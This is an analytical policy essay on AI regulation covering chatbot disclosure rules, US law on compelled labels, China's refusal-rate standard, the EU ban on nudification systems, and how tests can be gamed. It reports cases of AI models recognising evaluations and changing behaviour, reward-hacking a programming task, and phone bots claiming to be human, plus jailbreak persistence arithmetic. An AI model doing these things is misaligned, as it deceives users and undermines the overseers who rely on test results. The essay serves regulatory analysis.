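New York and California have added timed reminders for companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners. Since November 2025, New York has required a notice at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours if the conversation continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires reminders every three hours only for users the company knows are minors, and these must also suggest taking a break. The company must notify adults if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human.

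An inspector can use a stopwatch to check that a companion chatbot reminds users every three hours that it is software. But someone who talks to it for two hours every evening will never see the second reminder. Most users also already know that they are talking to software, so if the danger is emotional dependence, there is little reason to expect a reminder to work as well as a limit on how the chatbot behaves.

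Ordinary software can display the notice on a screen whatever the model writes. Giving notice is harder on a phone call, because the model may have to answer "Are you a real person?" and a business can instruct it to play a human employee. In 2024, Wired found that a phone bot from Bland AI would follow instructions to claim it was human.

Models given a human role often keep to it. *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* (2025) assigned professional roles to 16 open-weight models and asked about their expertise. Models playing a financial adviser disclosed that they were AI in about 31% of their first answers, and models playing a neurosurgeon did so in less than 4%, even though a person has more to lose by mistaking an AI for a neurosurgeon. The models might have disclosed this more often if asked directly whether they were human, so a disclosure rule needs to specify the role,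 the question and the number of attempts. The rule should also apply to the business that writes the model's instructions, since the model may be following them correctly.

### Compelled labels in American law

A label requirement forces someone to say something, so in the United States it must satisfy the First Amendment. California's AB 2839, passed in 2024, let people sue over deceptive election deepfakes. The law allowed satire only with a disclosure, which in a video had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an artificially altered voice, sued the day the governor signed the law.

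The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) blocked most of the law and accepted that the disclosure would make Kohls's video "almost unviewable." The rule could easily have this effect. If a title takes up a fifth of the screen's height, a ten-word disclosure in the same size needs four or five lines and covers most or all of the picture. The FCC's 4% rule would have required far less space. Judge John Mendez wrote that labeling requirements "could pass constitutional muster" if they were narrow enough.

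The standard depends on who is speaking and why. When a law restricts political speech because of its content, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. Businesses get less protection: under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require them to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in their advertising, unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome. Mendez held that California's label would fail even under a lower standard.

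San Francisco required health warnings to cover at least 20% of advertisements for sugary drinks. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked the requirement, partly because the city's own evidence suggested that a warning half that size would work. A government that sets a label's size without testing smaller ones therefore risks having a court block the requirement.

Mendez made the ban on enforcing AB 2839 permanent in August 2025. His *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in regulating them. But the law punished deepfakes that harmed a candidate and not flattering ones, and it let almost anyone who received one sue. California also hadn't shown that fact-checking or public education would fail. Bloomberg Law's *California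 Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025) reports that the ruling held that the law both censors and compels speech.

Mendez had already rejected AB 2655, a related law that required large platforms to label some election deepfakes, as Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025) notes. He found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

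Also in August 2025, another judge in the same district held that a required cancer warning on cosmetics containing titanium dioxide violated the First Amendment and permanently barred new lawsuits to enforce it, according to Morgan Lewis' *Court Holds Prop 65 TiO2 Warning Violates First Amendment* (2025). That warning differs from an AI label because scientists can dispute whether a cosmetic poses a cancer risk, while a company normally knows whether its own software generated a picture.

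AI labels on commercial products are therefore easier to defend than labels on political satire. A rule that a customer service bot must identify itself is probably the easiest to defend, because the statement is short, factual and relevant to the customer. California's SB 942 avoids much of the problem by requiring AI companies only to offer users a visible label. But someone who wants to deceive people will decline the label.

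### Testing labels on people

Regulators could test labels as they test child-resistant bottles, by measuring the result they want. They could have a panel scroll through a realistic feed, then ask which posts contained AI images, whether a label means that a post is false, and whether an unlabeled picture must be real. A label design would pass if enough people answered correctly.

Testing the label on every advertisement would be too expensive, but a government could test one standard icon in several sizes and let everyone use the smallest version that passed. Companies that preferred their own design would have to test it the same way. In its submission on the EU code, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, asked for user testing before deployment. The Commission tested its icons and could now require the text that improved them. A smaller label with better wording might pass such a test even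 if one that meets China's 5% rule failed.

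## Can refusal be specified and tested?

China has a numerical standard for refusals as well as for labels. A chatbot passes if it refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) sets these limits. It took effect on November 1, 2025, as national standard GB/T 45654-2025.

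The T in the number marks a recommended standard, and both refusal limits are in an appendix headed "for reference." Companies still have good reason to meet them, because the standard supports the official filing process for AI services that can shape public opinion. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), an earlier version from the same technical committee, TC260, called for companies to submit a safety assessment when they filed.

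The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that China's internet regulator was also testing companies' chatbots by asking them long lists of questions, many about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the newspaper that the company's model failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear and took months to pass, according to Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*.

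### How the test works

A company first prepares three banks of questions. The largest has at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, which range from promoting terrorism to disclosing trade secrets. Testers put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model and have people review the answers. They also use software to check the answers to at least 1,000 questions. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

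The other two banks have at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse and the other contains questions it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 from each bank and apply the 95% and 5% limits.

The main text of the standard says that a model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or are obviously attempts to obtain illegal or "unhealthy" information, and must answer all others. The appendix allows some wrongful answers and some wrongful refusals.

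The refusal bank must cover only 17 of the 31 risks, those concerning political and other prohibited content and discrimination. Endangering someone's physical or mental health is one of the other 14. A company could therefore build a refusal bank with no questions about self-harm, although the larger bank must include at least 20 questions on endangering health.

The list doesn't mention weapons either, though the items on terrorism and violence might cover them. In 2024, TC260 told companies to watch for models that could help someone create biological or chemical weapons, but the 2025 standard has no equivalent passage.

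### Safety and censorship in the same score

The listed risks include political speech, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, "harming the national image" and undermining national unity. Refusing to help a terrorist and refusing to discuss a massacre can each add one point to the same score, so the test serves both safety and censorship. In 2024, most Chinese chatbots rejected questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square on June 4, 1989, according to the Financial Times article.

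The limit on wrongful refusals makes it harder for a model to refuse all questions on sensitive topics. The bank of questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, as well as subjects such as health and gender. But a company can satisfy this part of the test with the government's approved account of events, because the test measures only whether the model answers, not whether the answer is complete or fair. Under the larger bank, a candid answer may even count against the model if reviewers decide that it harms the national image.

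In any country that required a refusal rate, a later government could add political subjects to a forbidden list that began with weapons and child abuse, because the statistics work equally well whatever is on the list. Legislators can reduce that risk by keeping the list short and writing it into the statute, so that officials can't extend it without a vote.

### What a sample of 300 can show

Suppose testers draw exactly 300 questions that a model should refuse. The pass mark is then 285 refusals, so the model may answer up to 15. If the model is equally likely to refuse each question, the binomial formula gives its chance of passing.

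| True refusal rate | Chance of at least 285 refusals in 300 | Answers to a million forbidden requests |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 10% | 70,000 |
| 95% | 57% | 50,000 |
| 97% | 98% | 30,000 |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 10,000 |

A model that refuses 93% of forbidden questions, short of the required 95%, passes the test about one time in ten. If its developer could run the test five times with fresh questions, the model would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once. A model exactly at both limits, refusing 95% of forbidden questions and 5% of legitimate ones, would pass both tests only about a third of the time.

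Regulators could reduce lucky passes at no cost to themselves by requiring a wider margin when the sample is small, as they do for child-resistant packaging. With a pass mark of 292 out of 300, a model with a true refusal rate of 95% would pass less than 5% of the time, while one with a rate of 99% would nearly always pass.

A better pass mark wouldn't make the 95% target itself stricter. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden requests still answers 50,000 out of every million. That may be tolerable for rude jokes about people from another province, but it is very poor protection against requests for help with a bomb.

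### Failures that an average can hide

A model can pass while answering every question about one of the listed risks. In the smallest bank the standard allows, 20 of the 500 questions that a model should refuse could concern terrorism and extremism. A random draw of 300 would contain about 12 of them. A model that answered all the questions on this risk and refused the rest would score about 96% on average, and it would pass about 95% of the time.

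The larger bank might not catch this failure. It must include at least 50 questions about the same risk, which is 2.5% of 2,000. A model that answered all of them harmfully and the rest harmlessly would score about 97.5%, above the required 90%.

A model could also stay within the 5% limit on wrongful refusals while refusing every question about China's political system, provided it answered nearly everything else. Language Log notes that some companies have similarly rejected every question about Xi.

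A regulator could fix this by setting a separate minimum for each risk, with stricter minimums for the most dangerous ones. The test would then need more questions. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 questions, with the model answering none of them, so 17 risks would need about 5,100. Software could put them to a model in an afternoon, but people would need much longer to write them and check the replies.

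### Users who keep trying

Even a separate score for each risk would be an average over questions written in advance, so it would be weak evidence of whether a user could get an answer by repeatedly rewording a request.

Suppose a model has an independent 5% chance of answering each time a user rewords a request. After 14 attempts the user is more likely than not to have succeeded, and after 60 the chance is about 95%. If the model refused 99.9% of the time, the user would need about 700 attempts for an even chance. Real attempts aren't independent. A model may consistently refuse requests about a subject however the user phrases them, but a user can also learn from each refusal, and once one wording works they can share it with thousands of people.

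The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its testers had bypassed the safeguards of every system they tested, though the best-protected systems took much more effort to bypass than before.

China's standard deals with persistent users mainly by limiting their attempts. Under the 2024 version, a company had to take measures such as suspending a user who entered illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. The Standardization Administration of China now lets the company choose the number but requires it to announce its rule to users. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a limit of five reduces a user's overall chance to 23%. That is a large improvement, although people can open new accounts, and a downloaded model has no accounts to suspend.

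Testers could measure persistence more directly by giving skilled people a fixed number of hours to obtain a forbidden answer, then recording how many succeeded and how long they took. The result would depend on the people chosen, so two teams might reach different verdicts on the same model. But it would come much closer to showing how hard it is to get an answer to a dangerous request, which is what a regulator wants to know.

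### What counts as a refusal?

The definitions section of GB/T 45654-2025 doesn't include "refusal." In the Financial Times article, when users asked sensitive questions, Baidu's chatbot told them to "try a different question," and Alibaba's said it had not yet learned how to answer. Both replies withhold the information, so they are probably refusals in practice. Replies that change the subject or are deliberately vague are harder to classify.

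A chatbot can sometimes reply well without refusing. If a user asks why people from a certain region are dishonest, it might explain that the premise is false. The explanation contains none of the 31 risks, so it should pass the test of 1,000 questions. But if the same question is in the refusal bank, a strict tester could count the reply as a failure. The company would then have an incentive to replace the helpful correction with "I can't discuss that."

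Partial answers cause a similar difficulty. A model may give a warning and then half of the instructions, or agree enthusiastically and produce something useless. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) propose a score that distinguishes these cases. A refusal scores 0, and any other reply gets the average of two ratings between 0 and 1, for how specific and how convincing it is. A detailed, credible answer therefore scores close to 1 and an empty one close to 0. Because the second rating depends on what convinces the grader, a confident but wrong answer to a technical question can score well unless an expert checks it.

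With a pass mark of 285, a few of these judgments can decide the result. If two graders disagreed about 2% of the 300 replies, those six disagreements could turn a passing score of 288 into a failing 282.

#### Languages and long conversations

The refusal banks must cover every language that the service supports, but the standard sets no minimum number of questions for each. A company that supports 20 languages could fill a bank of 500 questions with 25 in each language. If its model refused every forbidden question in 19 languages and answered every one in the twentieth, it would answer about 15 of the 300 drawn and pass slightly more than half the time. Scoring each language separately would expose the problem, but it would require testers who speak those languages well enough to recognize a harmful answer.

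The appendix doesn't describe a test of long conversations. In one, a user may make a series of requests that each look harmless but add up to something a model should refuse. A tester who grades replies one at a time could pass all of them. Grading the whole conversation makes more sense, but there are far more possible conversations than single questions, and each one takes longer to read.

#### Filters outside the model

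Many chatbots use separate filters to check what users type and what the model writes. A filter may block a dangerous reply that the model would have given, so a test's result depends on whether the tester includes the filters. The Standardization Administration of China defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any other processing. It applies the 90% requirement to that output and separately requires companies to screen what users enter.

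Measuring the direct output makes sense for a model that other companies will build on, because they may not install the same filters. It also suits open-weight models. But it requires the company's cooperation, whereas anyone with an account can test the finished service. A service can also fail on direct output even if its users never see a harmful reply. A law could require both measurements and set the stricter limit for the finished service.

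### Scores on published tests

Researchers have published many sets of questions for measuring refusals, and fewer for measuring wrongful refusals. *XSTest* (2024), by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, contains 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. With its standard instructions, Llama 2 (2023) refused 38% of the safe questions outright and partly refused another 22%, so its wrongful refusal rate was either 38% or 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count.

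A larger comparison suggests that models used to refuse requests rather indiscriminately. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on harmful requests and on harmless requests that sound harmful. The models that rejected the most harmful requests also tended to reject the most harmless ones, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9 (1 would mean identical rankings). A law that set only a minimum refusal rate would have pushed companies toward models that refused many legitimate requests.

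Newer models have done much better on both measures. Anthropic reported that in its tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, replied harmlessly to about 99% of prohibited requests and refused fewer than one in 1,000 benign ones. Both figures are well within China's limits. However, Anthropic chose the questions, and the benign ones were probably easier than those in *OR-Bench*, which the researchers selected because they tend to trigger refusals.

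A company can raise its wrongful refusal rate from below 1% to above 10% just by switching to harder questions. A legal limit of 5% therefore means little until someone sets the questions. In China, companies write the question banks for their own assessments, subject to the standard's minimums, and some firms prepare models for the official test.

### The EU's ban on nudification apps

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach, banning certain AI systems without setting a refusal rate. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material.

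A provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make this material. A provider of a system with other purposes breaks it if the banned material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the full wording. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the banned material, so an accidental image isn't a violation.

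The introduction to the European Union's amending regulation lists possible safeguards, including removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and finished images, detecting abuse and responding to reports. These measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. An image generator can therefore comply even if its model never refuses, provided a filter reliably blocks the material. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report, which addresses persistent users better than a one-time test does.

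Refusal is easier to specify here than in the Chinese standard, because few people have a legitimate reason to ask a general image generator for a nude picture of a real person. A provider can refuse all such requests while inconveniencing few users, much as Photoshop can refuse to open scans of banknotes. The law still allows doctors to make medical images, and it allows a service designed to make intimate pictures to operate if the service reliably collects and demonstrates the consent of the person shown. The European Union cites this narrow scope in defending the ban as a justified limit on free expression.

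#### Grok and the second part of the ban

The ban followed worldwide outrage over nonconsensual nude images made with Grok, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*. Grok is a general chatbot, so a ban limited to systems intended for nudification might not have covered it. The second part of the ban is well suited to such a case. Users obtained the images with ordinary requests and could do so repeatedly. xAI, which makes Grok, also ran the model on its own servers and could have changed its safeguards at any time.

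However, many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear. The ban covers exposed breasts, buttocks and genitals, as well as sexually explicit activity, but not partial nudity that reveals none of these. A system that made a picture of a classmate in a bikini against her will could therefore comply with this part of the AI Act, though other laws might still apply. The narrow definition makes the ban easier to test and to defend in court, but leaves out some of the abuse that prompted it.

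#### How a regulator could test image systems

Testing these safeguards creates a legal problem that testing a chatbot's political answers doesn't, because a failed test may produce an illegal image.

For pictures of adults, a regulator could recruit volunteers who consent in writing. A tester would upload their photographs and ask for nude versions without telling the system about the consent. If the system made the pictures, it would presumably do the same with a stranger's photograph. This would be evidence of a missing safeguard, obtained without making a nonconsensual image, and the tester could delete the pictures afterwards.

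Consent can't make images of child abuse lawful. The European Union says the ban should not prevent red-teaming (trying to make a system misbehave) or evaluation to check whether a system complies, where national law provides a defense for it. Someone who tests a system without that protection could commit a crime, so this work belongs with the authorities or organizations they authorize. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved AI companies and child protection charities run these tests. A company could also log whether its filters stop a request before the system creates any image, but this wouldn't test the filters that examine finished images.

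The tester must then decide what "reproducible" means. If a request produced a banned image in 1% of attempts, someone who tried 300 times would very probably get at least one. A regulator could reasonably call that reproducible, since software can send 300 requests with little effort, but a provider might argue that a 1% failure rate shows adequate safeguards. A stated number of attempts would make the rule more predictable, and the Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until January 8, 2027.

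#### Sites that advertise nudification

AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued in April that national laws on digital sexual violence varied widely, and that the AI Act could close a gap by holding providers and deployers accountable. Sites that openly offer to undress people advertise their intended purpose, so a regulator has to find the operators or cut off access to the sites, and hardly needs to measure how often they refuse. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU on December 3, the day after the ban took effect, though one day is far too short to judge the ban.

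Fines under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies the maximum is the lower of the two. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €70,000. Pressure on the companies that bring users to these sites may be more effective. On the first day of the ban, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps (*EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*).

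## Can developers or models game the tests?

Chinese AI companies can pay an agency to prepare a chatbot for the official question test. The Wall Street Journal reported on these agencies in December 2025. According to Telecomlive's summary of the report, *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, the agencies help companies train their chatbots to meet the censorship requirements and have become a "cottage industry."

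Preparation is legitimate if it teaches a model to refuse forbidden requests however users phrase them, because the higher score is then accurate. But an agency that has seen enough tests can also train the model on the questions most likely to come up. Suppose a chatbot refuses only 80% of forbidden requests from the public, but 75% of the test questions closely resemble ones that the agency has trained it to refuse every time. It will refuse about 95% of the test questions (0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 80%), which is the pass mark, while still answering one in five forbidden requests from the public. It isn't clear how much of the agencies' work consists of training models on likely test questions.

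Much of the Chinese test concerns political speech, so a company that games it may leave its users freer than the government intended. A company could use the same method to game a test about weapons.

Companies have many test questions they could use to train their models. In 2024 China's regulator required each company to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer, according to an earlier Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024). Roughly half the questions to decline were political. A company that trains its model on its own questions and then tests it on them learns little about how the model will handle questions written by others.

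### Tuning to public benchmarks

Western developers have had similar opportunities with public benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that companies use to compare their models. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a data company, wrote more than 1,000 new arithmetic problems in the style of a popular school mathematics benchmark. Some models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests they had learned the old ones, but the leading models' scores hardly dropped.

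In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on a site that ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. This version, which Meta had tuned for conversation, came second, while the downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Researchers also found that Meta had privately tried 27 variants on the site before the release. Even if 27 variants were equally good, chance would typically make the highest score about two standard errors too high.

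The site tightened its rules afterwards, and many benchmark makers now keep some questions private or replace them regularly. Models have also started to exploit weak tests without a developer's help. In November 2026, the researcher peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task with known flaws in its scoring (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The model moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the test measured and tailored its solution to the test's examples.

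### Repeated attempts

A company can pass a refusal test without changing its model if it can retake the test often enough. A model that refuses 93% of forbidden questions has about a 10% chance of meeting China's 95% threshold on a single test. Over ten tests, each with fresh questions, its chance of passing at least once is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

A higher pass mark helps, but it also fails more of the models that should pass. The table shows the odds for tests of 300 questions, again assuming that the model is equally likely to refuse each one.

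| Refusals needed to pass | 93% model passes one test | 93% model passes at least one of ten | 97% model passes one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 | 10% | 66% | 98% |
| 290 | 0.5% | 5% | 71% |
| 292 | 0.1% | 1% | 45% |

Counting every attempt is better. If the regulator combined the results of the ten tests, the 93% model would need 2,850 refusals in 3,000 questions, and its chance of passing would be far below one in 10,000. Testers of child-resistant packaging do something similar when they add more children to the test after a close result.

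A company that has repaired its model should get a new test. But it should have to report what it changed, and the regulator should publish the number of earlier failures alongside the passing result. Otherwise a company could make a trivial change after each failure and call the result a new model.

If regulators limit how many times a developer can attempt a test, they also need to check who is behind each attempt. In 2015 the organizers of ImageNet, a contest in recognizing objects in photographs, found that a team from Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 sets of results in under six months. The limit was two a week, or roughly 48 over that period. The organizers asked the team not to take part for a year, and Baidu apologized.

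Repeated tests also reveal the questions. If a regulator has a bank of 500 questions and draws 300 at random each time, a company will have seen 84% of the bank after two attempts and 94% after three.

### Noticing a test

Unlike Volkswagen's cars, a language model may recognize a test without special software, because the question looks contrived or resembles tests described in its training data. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count how often that text mentions being tested.

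The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined this question in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), a study of how easily people and software can monitor AI systems. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the study (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

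That 96% comes from an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intended, often in a staged scenario. The figure could be much lower for a list of short questions.

Chinese models have also become better at recognizing tests. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI in fictional scenarios that threatened the models' goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that their rate of recognizing the tests rose within a few months from almost zero to near that of American models. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5, an American model, was nearly 80%.

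If a model rarely says that it suspects a test, the result is hard to interpret. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such statements in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have suspected a test less often or written about its suspicions less often.

Montoya, Haskins and Adams showed in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that a model can behave differently in test-like settings even when its reasoning contains no detectable mention of a test. They trained coding models to use type hints, which are notes about the kind of data a program handles, more often in test-like settings than in ordinary ones. They then removed every detectable mention of a test from the reasoning. The gap between the two settings was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65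 in a smaller one. Because the researchers trained this difference into the models, the experiment doesn't show how common it is elsewhere.

### Changing behavior in a test

A model can detect a test and still give the same answer. The evidence is mixed on whether detecting a test changes a model's refusals.

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran 55 harmful requests 500 times each on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. They chose requests that tended to make the model mention a test.

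| What the model's reasoning mentioned | Share of harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| No test | 35% |
| A test of its abilities | 43% |
| A test of its safety | 80% |

The model refused in 45% of all runs. If the runs that mentioned no test are the best guide to ordinary use, the test overstated the refusal rate by about 10 percentage points. But the most blatantly dangerous requests may be both the easiest to recognize as tests and the ones any model is most likely to refuse. When each request counted equally, the gap in refusal rates between runs that mentioned no test and runs that mentioned a safety test shrank from 45 points to 35.

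Experiments that insert or remove statements about a test are better at separating cause from coincidence, but their results differ. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes two of them. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that such statements had a limited effect on open-weight models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that the statements made Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 refuse more often.

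Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They identified 5,000 units inside QwQ-32B, another open-weight model, whose activity changed when its reasoning mentioned a test. When they held these units at their usual values for other text, mentions of tests almost vanished and refusals fell. Refusals also fell in answers where the model wouldn't have mentioned a test anyway, and the loss of those mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the overall drop. About half of the drop occurred because the same units contribute directly to refusal. A model may therefore refuse more when it mentions a test partly because some of the same units are involved in both.

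A model's beliefs about the purpose of a test may matter more than whether it notices that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, whereas a regulator would fear that they would do better. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the wrong purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

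Some tests, such as China's, set one limit for questions a model should refuse and another for questions it should answer. Models that can detect tests complicate this design. A model that refused more whenever a prompt looked like a safety test would do better on the first kind of question and worse on the second. To do better on both, it would have to identify correctly which kind each question was. More capable models may be able to do this.

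The clearest recent example of models changing their behavior involves cheating rather than refusal. peralice tested Claude models in an environment with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line in the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Adding the line reduced the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but for Fable 5.1 the share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, but the difference between the two versions suggests that older experiments may be a poor guide to how new models behave.

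Anthropic's own tests also link awareness of being tested to behavior. In 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, a grader judged from the model's internal activity that this awareness had shaped a choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company doesn't report how large the effect was or whether it made the model look safer. A regulator needs to know both to correct a score.

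### Why refusals are more exposed than marks

The software that adds most marks and visible labels works the same way for regulators and other users, and nothing the model infers about a user turns it off. A company could still program it to treat inspectors differently, but someone would have to write the code, and investigators could find it.

To measure refusals, a regulator looks at how the model responds to requests. If the model responds differently to requests that look like tests, the score will be wrong even if nobody at the company intended to deceive anyone. Developers may cause this by accident. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a study in which training models on documents about evaluation design made them score as safer, though their reasoning didn't mention a test. Published safety tests and discussions of them are now common on the web, so they can easily end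 up in training data.

A phone bot's answer to a caller who asks whether it is human has the same weakness.

### Secret and refreshed questions

Companies can't train on the test questions if they don't know them. But questions are hard to keep secret, because a company that runs its own chatbot can read everything a tester sends to it. The regulator therefore shouldn't reuse questions. Each new set of 5,100 questions, enough to test each of China's 17 refusal risks separately, would take 850 hours to write and check at ten minutes per question.

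Secret questions also prevent the public from judging whether the test is fair, which matters when a government could add political subjects to it. A regulator could publish old questions after replacing them. It could also give each model some published questions and some new ones of similar difficulty, as Scale AI's researchers did. A much higher score on the published questions would be evidence that the model was tuned to them. A model could still recognize a new question as something a tester would ask.

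### Ordinary accounts

Chinese officials have tested at least one model at its developer's office, so the developer would have known who was testing it. According to Language Log, an employee in Hangzhou said a team from the internet regulator "sat in our conference room to do the audit."

Testers can instead open accounts as members of the public. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test that used accounts set to New York to ask three Chinese chatbots, including Baidu's and Alibaba's, the same series of questions in simplified Chinese. This method is cheap and tests the whole service, including its filters.

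Limits on users who keep asking forbidden questions make testing harder. To stay within China's 2024 limits, a tester would have had to mix in harmless questions and ask no more than four forbidden ones a day. At that rate, asking 300 forbidden questions from one account would have taken 75 days. Using 75 accounts would have been faster, but they might have attracted attention.

A determined company can also try to identify inspectors who use ordinary accounts. In Portland, Oregon, in 2014, Uber used clues such as credit card details and time spent near government offices to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers, and showed them cars that didn't exist. Even if the company can't tell who is asking, the model might still recognize a test from the question itself.

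### Real conversations

The most realistic questions come from real users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes old conversations, removes the last answer and has a new model write its own. OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations this way. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of the material from traditional tests.

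The method predicted how often several models would misbehave after release. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15 or about 7. The worst estimates were off by a factor of roughly ten.

Few ordinary conversations contain dangerous requests, so testing on them provides limited evidence about refusals. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a request that the model should refuse, a million conversations would contain only 100 such requests. Even if the model refused all 100, a tester could rule out only failure rates above about 3%. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and still uses adversarial tests for rare dangers.

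Using real conversations also raises privacy problems. OpenAI removed identifying information and used conversations only from people who had allowed it to use their data for improving its models. A regulator that demanded such records would read people's questions about their health, their marriages and, in some countries, their politics. Outsiders can use public collections instead, and OpenAI has published guidance for them. In its test, estimates from 100,000 public conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from its own recent data. The public estimates are accurate enough to detect a large change but not to enforce a 95% threshold.

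### Comparing tests with use

A regulator could also compare a model's refusal rate in the test with its rate in use, as the EU did when it added road tests to laboratory tests for cars. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has begun to track this kind of gap. Someone has to decide which of the users' requests were forbidden, and the comparison is only fair if those requests are similar to the test questions. Users ask for different things than testers do. If a model refuses 99% of test questions and 94% of forbidden requests from users, it may be refusing more because it is being tested, or the users may have phrased their requests more cleverly.

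Testers can avoid that problem by sending the same requests twice, once with a line saying that they are part of a safety test and once without it, as peralice did with shortcuts. This costs almost nothing, and a large difference between the two sets of responses would be a clear warning. A small difference is less reassuring, because a model that already suspects a test in 96% of runs may not change its behavior when told it is being tested.

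Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its awareness that it is being tested. Doing so revealed more misbehavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI. But results from Feng and colleagues suggest that suppression can directly weaken refusals, so a regulator might fail a model for behavior the test caused.

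Each method misses something, so a refusal rule should use several. If a model does well on new questions, through ordinary accounts and in replayed conversations, gaming is unlikely to explain all three results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits.

### Which tests are easiest to game?

Refusal tests are the easiest to game. A few hundred questions have to represent everything users might ask, so a developer can improve the score without improving much else. A company that takes the test repeatedly is also more likely to get a good score by chance, and the model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. A regulator who looks only at the score can't distinguish any of this from real improvement.

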